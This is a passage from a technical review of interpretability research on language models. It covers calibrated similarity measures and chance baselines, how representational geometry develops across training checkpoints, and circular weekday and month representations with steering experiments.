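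Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that two features of large models raise similarity scores without any real convergence. One is width, for the reason just derived. They proved that even when two models do partly overlap, raw CKA approaches 1 as width grows, if the overlap and the number of inputs stay fixed. The other is depth. Researchers rarely know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models offer 1,024 pairs, and, as with the 320 looks, the best of 1,024 chance scores tends to be higher than the best of 100.

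Their remedy is to estimate the chance level from the data. The analyst keeps $X$ as it is, shuffles the rows of $Y$ so that each input is paired with another input's activation, and computes the score again. Repeating this $K$ times gives a null distribution $s_1, \dots, s_K$. If the real score is $s$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : s_j \ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible pairings, so $p$ can never be zero. With 500 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Gröger and colleagues also define a calibrated score,

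$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0, \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. If chance reaches 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and perfect similarity stays at 1.

An analyst who reports the best of many layer pairs must repeat that search for each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to every layer and adding the highest score to the null distribution. Calibrating each pair first and then picking the best does not work. In simulations with unrelated noise, scores calibrated that way still rose with the number of layers.

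The team then repeated the original comparison, using 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia, 17 vision models and 12 language models. Before calibration, linear CKA between vision and language models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Calibration reduced this to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on Procrustes alignment, but only from 0.85 to 0.84 for neighbour overlap with $k = 10$.

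Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models also showed almost no agreement beyond chance on the exact distances between close neighbours, as measured by a version of CKA sensitive to those distances.

All 204 pairs of models were still significantly more similar than chance, on both global and local scores. The growth of global similarity with ability largely disappeared, though the remaining correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. Gröger and colleagues say that their hypothesis refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it, since models that shared a full geometry would also share neighbours.

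Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest a reason why neighbours might agree when distances don't. A network has more freedom in how it keeps two unrelated things apart than in how it puts two related things close together, because a high-dimensional space has many directions away from a given place but only one towards it. Once two things are far enough apart to be distinguished reliably, extra distance also makes no difference to the task. Large distances may therefore vary from seed to seed for no functional reason.

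### Replies to the Aristotelian view

Shi and colleagues give the most detailed reply, arguing that calibration can remove a real trend. The highest real score usually comes from one pair of layers, while the threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance level, which are those with the most effective dimensions. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model's is 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so calibration has turned an increase into a decrease. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same at every layer.

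Shi and colleagues found the effect in real models. Across three sizes of Meta's original LLaMA, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In BLOOMZ, the correlation fell from 0.89 to −0.02. In Pythia it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89, although they had registered a prediction that it would drop. When they compared models at a fixed depth and kept the original preprocessing, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

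That seems right, though the evidence for the global trend is also fragile. Two of the four families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The preprocessing matters even more. The original method clips extreme values before scaling each activation to length 1. Without the clipping, the middle-layer trend in BLOOMZ reversed for both CKA (from 0.70 to −1.00) and neighbour overlap (from 0.84 to −0.92), so it is poor support for either hypothesis.

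Studies disagree about how much calibration changes debiased CKA, and the disagreement is unresolved. The measure's chance level is already zero, so shuffling should leave it almost unchanged. Shi and colleagues found that calibration moved its trend by at most 0.06 in any family, but Gröger and colleagues report that calibration reduced its correlation with ability from 0.65 to −0.01.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, accept the calibration but dispute the conclusion that only local structure converges. Neighbour overlap measures which inputs are related, while CKA measures how strongly, so the two differ in more than whether they are local or global. To get a global measure that ignores distances, they link all the inputs in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the network of connections with the shortest total length,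 and count the links that two models share. This overlap remained after calibration and generally grew with model capacity. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to match, agreement weakened and the trend with capacity flattened, both for trees and for neighbours.

The distinction is a good one, but comparing minimum spanning trees still mostly measures neighbour overlap. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared.

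*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) is more sceptical than Gröger and colleagues. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, which may mean only that pictures of cars sit near other pictures of cars. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million image–caption pairs instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still more than 10,000 times the chance level, so the relationship is real, but the two models agree on broad categories and very little on the details within them.

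A shape is easier to replicate across language models than between vision and language models. Shi and colleagues measured how neighbour overlap changes as the set of inputs grows. Each doubling of the set cut the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs, but by less than 1% for pairs of Pythia-410M models trained from different seeds. The retrained models' close neighbours still match at a level of detail where those of vision and language models don't.

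The dispute affects what we should expect to recur. If relations are more stable than distances, a new model is more likely to put the days of the week in calendar order than to space them evenly, and more likely to keep neighbouring cities together on a map than to get the distances right. But all of these scores average over hundreds of varied inputs, and a weekday ring accounts for very little of the total variation, so two models can score highly even if only one of them has the ring.

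### What shuffling can't rule out

Shuffling tests whether two models are completely unrelated, so a significant result doesn't show that they share a circle. Suppose two networks each put Saturday and Sunday at one point and the five working days at another. Their CKA is 1. A shuffle can equal this only if it puts both weekend days in the weekend positions, which happens one time in 21. So $p$ is about 0.048, which is significant at the usual level, although neither network has a ring.

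If a model encodes only that Saturday and Sunday belong together, they will sit next to each other on any ring the days happen to form. That leaves 120 possible orders instead of 360, so the days are three times as likely to fall in calendar order by chance.

Shuffling also doesn't show why two models match. If PCA bends any ordered list into a smooth curve, it will do so in both models, and shuffling one list will destroy the match just as it would for a real shared shape. Shuffling will also destroy the match if both models learned the pattern from similar text. Static word embeddings are the better baseline for testing that explanation.

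Even a well-established loop does not identify the variable behind it. A loop of months, for instance, could reflect the calendar or the weather. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) presents a method that takes a list of candidate angles from the analyst and finds which of them wind around the loop. Grande and Meilă tested it on molecular simulations and recordings of the brain cells that track head direction. The method can only choose among the candidates it is given, but it can report that none of them explains the loop.

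The p-value is also valid only if the inputs are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Sentences from the same article are not interchangeable, and neither are consecutive years. Shuffling grouped inputs freely breaks up the groups, so any two models whose representations separate the groups will look significantly similar. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling only within groups, or moving whole groups together.

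### Untrained networks as a second baseline

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but it has the same tokenizer, architecture and inputs as its trained counterpart. Any similarity between two such random networks therefore comes from something other than training.

Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, measured this while studying which models best predict brain activity. Parra trained 25 copies of GPT-2 small with the same tokenizer, using five seeds for each of five kinds of text: children's stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. Parra ran 243 English sentences through the models and computed the CKA between seeds, averaged over the last eight of the twelve layers.

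| Training text | CKA between seeds |
|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.90 |
| Machine code | 0.86 |
| C | 0.81 |
| Python | 0.71 |
| Assembly code | 0.69 |
| None (random weights) | 0.674 |

Two models trained on assembly code have a CKA of 0.69 on English sentences, but two untrained networks already reach 0.674 (last row), so training seems to have added almost nothing to the models' agreement. Without that baseline, 0.69 might look like fairly good replication. The baseline is rough because it comes from a single pair, the only two untrained networks Parra kept for this analysis.

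Parra reports that the untrained networks' activations had between 62 and 83 effective dimensions in the first and last layers, which by Shi and colleagues' formula gives a chance level between about 0.26 and 0.34. The untrained pair's similarity is far above that, so it would very probably have been significant in a shuffling test, even though neither network had learned anything.

Gröger and colleagues, by contrast, passed the same random numbers through pairs of unrelated random networks and found that calibrated CKA stayed at zero. The inputs may explain the difference. Random numbers have no structure for a network to preserve, but many of Parra's inputs overlapped heavily, because the sentences came in groups of about ten on one topic and the models read all the earlier sentences in a group before each new one. Even random weights can preserve some of that overlap.

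Subtracting 0.674 from the other scores would be too simple, though. Parra calls the untrained models "a matched reference, not a permutation null", and they don't provide a p-value. Their raw CKA also includes more chance similarity than the trained models' does, because the trained models had far fewer effective dimensions. For the story models, the chance level is at most about 0.11, so the plain difference of 0.23 probably understates what training added. Computing debiased CKA for both the trained and untrained models would give a cleaner comparison.

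High similarity between seeds shows that training gives a repeatable result, but that result may still be poor. The machine-code models were almost as similar across seeds as the story models, yet their activations had only about three effective dimensions. Their shared arrangement of the sentences was very simple, and in Parra's main comparison it matched the brain recordings no better than random weights did.

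Parra also warns that correlations across the twelve layers of one model are not twelve independent replications. Likewise, a ring that appears in 20 consecutive layers is one finding about one model. For untrained networks, the sample size is the number of sets of starting weights. The step-0 checkpoints in PolyPythias provide ten sets for each model size.

An untrained network is a harder baseline to beat for some claims than for others. It will rarely put the weekdays in calendar order, so beating it on that test proves little. But untrained networks may do well on similarity scores and on probes that can use the input words directly, so the comparison is essential for claims based on those measures.

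### Which baseline answers which objection

| Objection to a reported match | Baseline that answers it |
|---|---|
| The analyst searched until the right order appeared | The share of all possible orders that the searched planes show |
| Wide models always score highly | Shuffled pairing, or debiased CKA |
| The score is the best of many layer pairs | Shuffled pairing, with the search repeated for every shuffle |
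| The models only recognise groups of inputs | Shuffling within groups |
| Any network of this design would match on these inputs | Untrained networks with the same tokenizer, from several seeds |
| The pattern is already in the text | Static word embeddings or raw word counts |
| The models don't use the shape | None of these; it takes an intervention in each model |

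## Following a shape through training checkpoints

An untrained network is the first checkpoint of a training run. An analyst can load later checkpoints to find out when a shape appears, and the timing is evidence about why it is there. If a ring of days is already there at step 0, the method or the architecture produced it. If it forms while the model is still learning which words tend to occur together, that fits the view that it comes from the training text. If it forms as the model learns to answer questions about days, the model may well use it. None of this is proof, because a model learns many things in the same thousand steps.

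No published study appears to have followed the weekday ring or the number helix through a language model's pretraining. It is less clear whether any has followed the world map. The closest study is *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), which follows the wave components of a network's weights as it learns modular addition. The evidence from language models concerns the activation space as a whole, or other structures within it.

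### Fixing the measurement and the schedule

The analyst chooses the sentences, token, layer and score using only the last checkpoint, preferably from a run that won't count as evidence. Engels and colleagues could see the weekday circle at many but not all layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Picking the best layer afresh at every checkpoint would therefore give the analyst dozens of chances at each step to find a ring by luck. But a structure can move to other layers during training, so scoring only one fixed layer could miss it. The safest approach is to report the score at every layer and checkpoint but apply the pass mark only at the layer named in advance.

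Models change fastest at the start of training, so the checkpoints should be spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Pythia's public checkpoints suit this well because they cover step 0, every power of two from 1 to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used 19 of them, roughly doubling the step each time. In Pythia-1B, their measure of how widely a sentence's activations spread across directions dipped briefly between steps 8 and 64, which they would have missed if they had loaded only every thousandth step.

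Liu and colleagues also sorted the model's layers into two groups by how their geometry developed, then checked whether the grouping depended on any one checkpoint. When they dropped each checkpoint in turn, every layer stayed in its group. When they resampled the checkpoints at random, each layer stayed in its group in at least 92% of the resamples.

With a schedule like this, we can date a change only to within a factor of two, so a shape first seen at step 256 could have appeared at any point after step 128. Pythia's checkpoints are also sparse during an important change in the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for every possible next token. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the readout in three Pythia models reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600, a stretch with only two public checkpoints.

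### Separating rotation, growth and ability

Suppose the analyst finds the weekday plane at the last checkpoint and projects all the earlier activations onto it. At step 4,000 the ring is already complete, but it lies in a plane that makes two principal angles of 60° with the final one. The projection multiplies its radius by cos 60°, or one half. As the plane turns towards its final position, the ring will seem to double in size, although its actual shape and size never change. If only one of the angles is 60°, the same ring will look like an ellipse that gradually becomes a circle.

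To measure rotation, the analyst aligns each checkpoint to the last one with a Procrustes fit on common words and reports the principal angles before and after alignment. The unaligned angles are more informative between checkpoints than between seeds, because training changes the weights gradually and nearby checkpoints share much of their coordinate system. Alignment can also hide a real match. He and colleagues used Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000 to test whether the model preferred "are" to "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The step-1,000 readout was right 80.0% of the time, and the final checkpoint's readout, applied to the same activations, was right 92.5% of the time. After they rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible, its accuracy fell to 56.6%.

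To measure growth, the analyst needs a score that ignores the plane's orientation. One option is the share of the variation between days that follows a single wave per week. Let $x_d$ be the average activation for day $d$, numbered 0 to 6, with the mean of all seven subtracted. Then

$$F = \sum_{d=0}^{6} x_d\, e^{-2\pi i d/7}, \qquad \text{ring share} = \frac{2\|F\|^2}{7\sum_d \|x_d\|^2}.$$

The share is 1 for an evenly spaced ring in calendar order and averages 1/3 when the days are shuffled. Rotation does not change it. However, a model that only separates Saturday and Sunday from the working days scores 0.65. The share can therefore rise from 0.33 to 0.65 during training without a ring forming, so each checkpoint still needs the tests of order and topology. The analyst should also record the ring's radius relative to the typical distance between ordinary words, since even a tiny ring can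 have a share of 1.

Of the three, ability is the hardest to assign to a checkpoint, because a model can express what it has learned only through its readout, which is still being trained. He and colleagues found that a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B at step 512 could predict with almost no errors whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the two verb forms was still at chance. They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. The slower it learned, the larger the early gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's. So when a shape seems to appear before an ability, the model may already have the ability but not yet be able to express it.

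It therefore helps to plot the accuracy of a probe for the correct answer next to the model's own accuracy. The probe needs a baseline at step 0. On a task about which of two people receives an object, a probe on Pythia-6.9B was already 92.8% accurate before the model had been trained.

When a shape and an ability grow together during training, the correlation between them is weak evidence of a link, because almost any two things that improve with training are correlated. Liu and colleagues measured how sharply activations change direction from one token to the next, and how well those activations predict brain recordings of people reading the same sentences. Across the checkpoints of Pythia-160M, sharper turns were associated with worse predictions (median correlation −0.84). After they controlled for the training step, the relation was no longer negative in five of the six brain areas.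 In Pythia-1B it stayed negative in all six, which is much better evidence of a link.

Claims about which came first also depend on the thresholds. A fair rule dates each curve by the checkpoint at which it completes half of its total rise, provided it stays above that level for the next two checkpoints. The analyst then repeats the procedure on several seeds and counts how often the shape came first. If both orders were equally likely, the shape would come first in all five of five seeds about 3% of the time.

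### Collapse, expansion and compression

The space around a shape changes too. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured this with two numbers. Both start from a PCA of the final-layer activations at the last token of many text samples. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th component, the effective rank is

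$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because one direction dominates. (The effective number of dimensions in the last section's formula for chance similarity is a stricter count, which gives 1.9 for the same shares.)

The other number is the eigenspectrum decay $\alpha$, which describes how quickly the variance falls from one component to the next. It is the exponent when the variance of the $i$-th component is fitted to $i^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it has a hundredth. A large $\alpha$ therefore goes with a low effective rank.

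Li and colleagues tracked both numbers in OLMo-2 models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, from the Allen Institute for AI, and in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion. The training loss fell almost steadily, but the geometry went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** While the learning rate is still ramping up, the activations shrink onto a few dominant directions, and the model's output is repetitive and ignores context. Li and colleagues call this "warmup".
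- **Expansion.** The effective rank grows two- to threefold and $\alpha$ falls. In Pythia, the match between the model's predictions and the counts of short phrases in its training data peaks towards the end of this "entropy-seeking" phase.
- **Compression.** Variance concentrates again along the leading directions, so the effective rank falls and $\alpha$ rises. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, comes in this "compression-seeking" phase.

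The same sequence appeared in two model families and across a wide range of sizes, which is good evidence that it is a regular feature of this kind of training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its link to abilities is only a correlation. They did reproduce the phases in a simple linear model trained by gradient descent. Compression disappeared in that model unless some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. The sequence may also continue beyond these phases, because the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

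The phases can change measurements of a small shape even when the shape itself stays the same. A ring of constant size accounts for a larger share of the variance when the rest of the space collapses and a smaller share when it expands. The chance level of raw CKA also depends on how many directions carry the variance, so CKA between two seeds could rise and fall with the phases even if the models' real agreement never changed. The shuffled baseline therefore has to be recomputed at each checkpoint.

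The phases also reveal little about any particular plane. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten components of Pythia-1B's activations, the model's accuracy on a four-option science test fell from 84% to 23%, about what guessing would give. When they removed only those ten components, accuracy was 85%. Effective rank depends heavily on the directions with the most variance, but the model's accuracy on this test did not depend on them.

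### When seeds agree

Repeating the analysis on several seeds raises the question of when during training to compare them. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart the seeds' predictions were, using five of the ten PolyPythias runs at each size. If two seeds give the next token $s$ the probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$, their divergence is

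$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

which is zero only if the predictions are identical. They averaged this over 4,662 positions in held-out text, at checkpoints spaced by powers of two, and found four phases.

| Training steps | Predictions of different seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly change | Giving every token about the same probability |
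| 16 to 256 | Converge sharply | Learning how common each token is, whatever the context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Diverge sharply | Starting to use context |
| 2,000 onwards | Slowly reconverge in larger models | Getting better at using text from much earlier in the passage |

Each model's predictions kept improving throughout, so between steps 256 and 2,000 models with different seeds were improving in different ways. The last phase begins as induction heads form. These are attention components that continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, and Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that they may also stabilise training.

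Seeds of larger models reconverged faster. Those of the smallest models hardly reconverged and finished about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain size to learn a stable distribution, but they did not test this directly. Seeds ended up agreeing well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they agreed less at the end than before training. One possible reason for the effect of size is that a small model lacks the capacity to learn every rare word well, so each seed learns a different selection. This is a guess, and Pythia's smaller models also train with higher learning rates, so size may not be the only cause.

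These results concern outputs, and nobody has shown that shapes change in the same way during training. They are still a reason to compare seeds at several matched steps, because seeds that agree at step 256 may have learned little more than the same word frequencies, and a disagreement at step 2,000 may disappear later.

### When particular structures appear

He and colleagues' study of vocabulary probably gives the most relevant evidence of when a weekday ring forms during training. Each token has its own row of numbers in the readout. At each checkpoint of Pythia-160M, He and colleagues fitted probes to recognise 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals, from these rows. The median accuracy rose from chance to 87%, and 33 of the categories made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Some of the final accuracy came from splitting variants such as "dog" and "Dog" between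 the training and test sets, but keeping variants in the same set lowered the accuracy only to 84% and left the early rise unchanged. If the weekday ring comes from simple statistics about which words occur together, it should appear at about the same time. PolyPythias has the checkpoints needed to test this prediction, and its ten seeds at 19 checkpoints make only 190 small models to run.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, determined when a context-dependent structure appears during training. Zhou gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", and measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. Zhou then compared this change before and after swapping the two facts. The cosine between the two should be +1 if the model represents the question by the person's name, and −1 if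 it represents the question by the fact's place in the list, because the swap would then reverse the change.

In OLMo-2-7B, the cosine was +0.98 after 5 billion training tokens and −0.61 by 42 billion, when the model still answered only half the questions correctly. So the model switched from names to positions before it could answer reliably. This is one run with ten checkpoints, and the delay could partly come from the readout. The switch was complete about 1% of the way through training, close to the part of training where He and colleagues found the most change in the same model's readout. That peak was not statistically significant.

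Zhou also found a structure that moves between layers during training. Adding the vector for "second fact instead of first" to a new prompt should make the model answer with the second fact. At block 16, which worked best in the finished model's selection tests, these edits succeeded 50.1% of the time after 210 billion training tokens, close to the ceiling of 56.8%. The success rate then declined as the structure shifted to other layers. Someone who looked only at block 16 might have concluded that the model was losing the structure.

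The evidence for moral concepts is weaker. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe on OLMo-2 1B for each of six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe learned a direction that separates sentences on its theme from matched neutral ones. The geometric score was the average cosine between the six directions, measured at 37 checkpoints.

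| Step | Average cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the geometry settles before accuracy does. At step 2,000 the cosine was closer to its peak than accuracy was. But accuracy had levelled off by step 5,000, while the cosine kept falling for another 31,000 steps, so one could equally say that accuracy settled first. The early rise in the cosine may also partly reflect more accurate probes. If noise leaves each fitted direction with a cosine of 0.8 to the true one, it shrinks the cosine between two fitted directions to about 0.64 of its true value. As the model's representations become clearer and the noise falls, the measured cosine will rise even if the true directions don't change.

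The same paper also reports how many effective dimensions the six directions span, but this score could not have shown any development. It was five at every checkpoint, including step 0. Five is the maximum for six directions after subtracting their mean, and random directions reach it too.

All of these dates come from single runs. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, did compare development across four seeds of a 3-million-parameter model. They mapped tokens by how strongly the model's prediction of each one responds to changes in the weights of its 16 attention heads. The maps looked very similar across seeds, with little grouping by token type at step 900 and clear bands by the end of training. But the maps show sensitivity rather than activations, and they compared the seeds mainly by eye.

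### Two false trajectories

In Reblitz-Richardson's first version of the moral trajectory, the average cosine seemed to jump between two levels, about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. The probes had no fixed random seed, and the job had stopped and resumed in batches. Rerunning it with a fixed seed removed the jumps and left the smooth rise and slow fall in the table, so the jumps were not evidence that the model reorganised its moral concepts at regular intervals.

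Each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training examples, so many different directions could separate the examples perfectly, and the random start probably influenced which one the probe learned. The accuracy curve was smooth both times and did not reveal the problem. Fixing the seed removes the jumps, but the result still depends on one arbitrary start. Fitting each probe from ten starts at every checkpoint would show how much the start matters. Spikes at round-numbered checkpoints are also a reason to check how the job ran before looking for a cause in the model.

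The other false trajectory came from the choice of checkpoints. To follow the readout through training, He and colleagues fitted one sparse dictionary to all the rows at 32 checkpoints together. Each feature keeps its identity throughout but can grow, shrink or change direction. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features were "early-decaying", meaning strong near the start and much weaker later. OLMo-2-7B had few such features. This apparent difference between the two families came from their first public checkpoints, which are at step 0 for Pythia and step 150 for OLMo-2-7B.

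He and colleagues therefore fitted a new dictionary to 32 Pythia-1B checkpoints beginning at step 256. The early-decaying share fell to 0.02%, although the model was the same. Decay before step 256 does not explain the drop, because the share was still 25.4% when the team removed everything before that step from the original dictionary's curves. The decay was therefore detectable in the later checkpoints, but only with a dictionary that had also been fitted to the earliest ones. The apparent difference between Pythia and OLMo may only reflect which checkpoints the developers released.

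The early-decaying share in Pythia-160M also depended on the dictionary settings, ranging from 6.8% to 46.1% across different widths and sparsity penalties. The date of the main reorganisation was far more stable, and fell in the same window in 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries. When a method fits all the checkpoints together, as a single PCA of the whole run does, the result for one checkpoint can depend on which others are included. Aligning each checkpoint separately to the last one avoids this, so leaving out step 0 doesn't change the score at step 1,000.

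## Circles of weekdays and months across models

Researchers have looked for the weekday ring in fully trained models from several families, and they nearly always find the days in calendar order. They disagree about whether the distance between two days is meaningful and whether models use the ring to calculate.

### How the circle came to light

In 2024 many researchers expected a language model to store each concept along a single direction. Engels and colleagues wanted to find concepts that need at least two dimensions, without choosing the concepts in advance, so they searched the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. For GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 dictionary directions from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by hand. Three clusters contained circles, one each for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. For Mistral 7B, they inspected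 roughly 2,000 clusters from layer 8 and found the circles of days and months again, but nothing else as clear.

Although the researchers inspected many plots, there were few chances for a weekday ring to appear by luck, because only a cluster that responds to weekdays could show one. They also scored every GPT-2 cluster on whether its points need two dimensions, so that they relied less on visual judgment. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000, so the scores are useful for drawing up a shortlist but don't identify circles by themselves.

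The Mistral circles had some extra occupants. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" fell between December and January.

### Moving a point around the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They combined every starting day with every offset from one to seven days, and did the same for months.

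| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing a random day or month would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right, so GPT-2's scores are close to chance.

For the two larger models, the team plotted the first two principal components of activations at the weekday or month token. The circle was missing at some layers, which they did not list, but it may still exist in dimensions the plots don't show. The number of days comes before the weekday in these prompts, so it also affects the activation. It accounts for much of the straight-line structure in the plots. Gupta and colleagues studied the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, using plainer sentences and all the activation dimensions. The average activations for the seven weekdays kept their calendar order at every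 layer they checked, from 2 to 28.

The intervention worked as follows. Within the first five principal components, the team fitted a linear probe that sends day number $\alpha$ to the point

$$(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)).$$

The intervention changed Monday to Wednesday by moving the activation to Wednesday's point on the circle and replacing the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. This removes any other information about the day from that layer and token. If the model uses the circle to determine the day, its answer to "Two days from Monday is" should change from Wednesday to Friday.

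In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score averaged 2.58 above the old one's, making the new answer about 13 times as probable. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

The probe and the plane from the autoencoder cluster both came from layer 8. At layer 6, the probe had no useful effect, but the cluster's plane still gave the new answer a lead of 2.32. The plane found without labels therefore carried over better than the one fitted to labels, though this is only one task in one model.

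### Rings in newer families

David and Fomin (2026, *Context Is King*) studied eight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how much the average activations for each pair of days differ with the number of steps between those days around the week. With no special instructions, the score was 0.59 in Gemma 31B and 0.77 in Qwen 27B. A model that only separated the weekend from the working days would score about 0.23, so both models represent much more of the calendar than that distinction.

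David and Fomin's paper is mostly about rings that the prompt creates. They told the models that a scrambled week was the only valid one, then read the activation at the end of the prompt. In Gemma 31B, the scrambled order scored 0.87 and the usual order −0.03, though the usual order was still present at the weekday's own token. Among the smaller models, Qwen 9B mostly kept the usual order (0.44, against 0.10 for the scrambled one), and Llama 3.1 8B hardly picked up the scrambled order.

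Their significance test shuffled the day labels 2,000 times. In the two largest models, all ten scrambled weeks passed with $p \le 0.008$, not far from 1/360, the lowest p-value possible with seven items. They also ran persistent homology on unrelated words, such as "apple" and "river", after declaring them to be a cycle. The longest-lasting loop was 11.5 times as persistent as in random points for Gemma 31B, and 8.4 times for the smallest Gemma. These are good checks that a model can build a ring on request, but they provide little evidence about the ring it learned in training.

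Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, covered more families, with calendar dates in place of weekdays. Each prompt said when three people did something ("Anna took a bus on the 16th of January") and asked who did it first. The method starts from a proposed shape and finds the linear projection $W$ that best reproduces its distances, by minimising

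$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i - x_j)\|^2 - d_{ij}^2\right)^2.$$

For a circle, $d_{ij} = 2\sin(\pi\delta_{ij})$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the shorter way around the year between dates $i$ and $j$, as a fraction of the year. The team repeated the fit for lines, semicircles, separate clusters and other shapes, and compared the errors on held-out examples.

A circle fitted the dates best in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2 to 70 billion parameters, though in one base model the best fit was a variant of the circle with discrete steps. A straight line from January to December would be enough to tell who went first, which suggests that the circle was already in the models rather than built for the task. But the scores of different shapes were often close, and the team needed repeated resampling to separate them. The projection can also stretch the space, so a good fit shows that the date can be computed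 from the activations with a linear formula, but not that the dates are evenly spaced.

The wording of the question changed the shape here too. When the prompt asked about seasons instead, the activations at the last token formed separate clusters. A replicator who finds no circle at that token may simply have used a prompt that asks a different question.

### Smooth steering and seven steps

If the ring is continuous, an analyst should be able to move the model's activations along it gradually. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) reported in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that this works in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28, near the end of the network, over all questions with the same answer. They fitted a smooth closed curve through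 the seven averages, and another through the model's average output probabilities for each answer.

Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because distances along any two curves that pass through the days in calendar order with roughly equal gaps will correlate almost perfectly, even if each curve runs through seven unrelated points.

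Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model by moving the activation along the curve in small steps, and the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

Gupta and colleagues built the curve in the same way but moved the activation along it much earlier in the model, at layer 2, at the weekday token of sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Steady movement around the ring now changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between.

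They also measured how strongly a tiny push at each point on and around the ring changes a late layer. Llama's map has seven minima, one at each day, which extend inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The effect of a push along the ring was 3.71 times as large between days as at the days in Llama, 6.68 times in Mistral 7B and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. Averaged over all directions, these ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The spokes are therefore clear in Mistral, shallow in Llama and essentially absent from GPT-2 XL, which has only mild steps.

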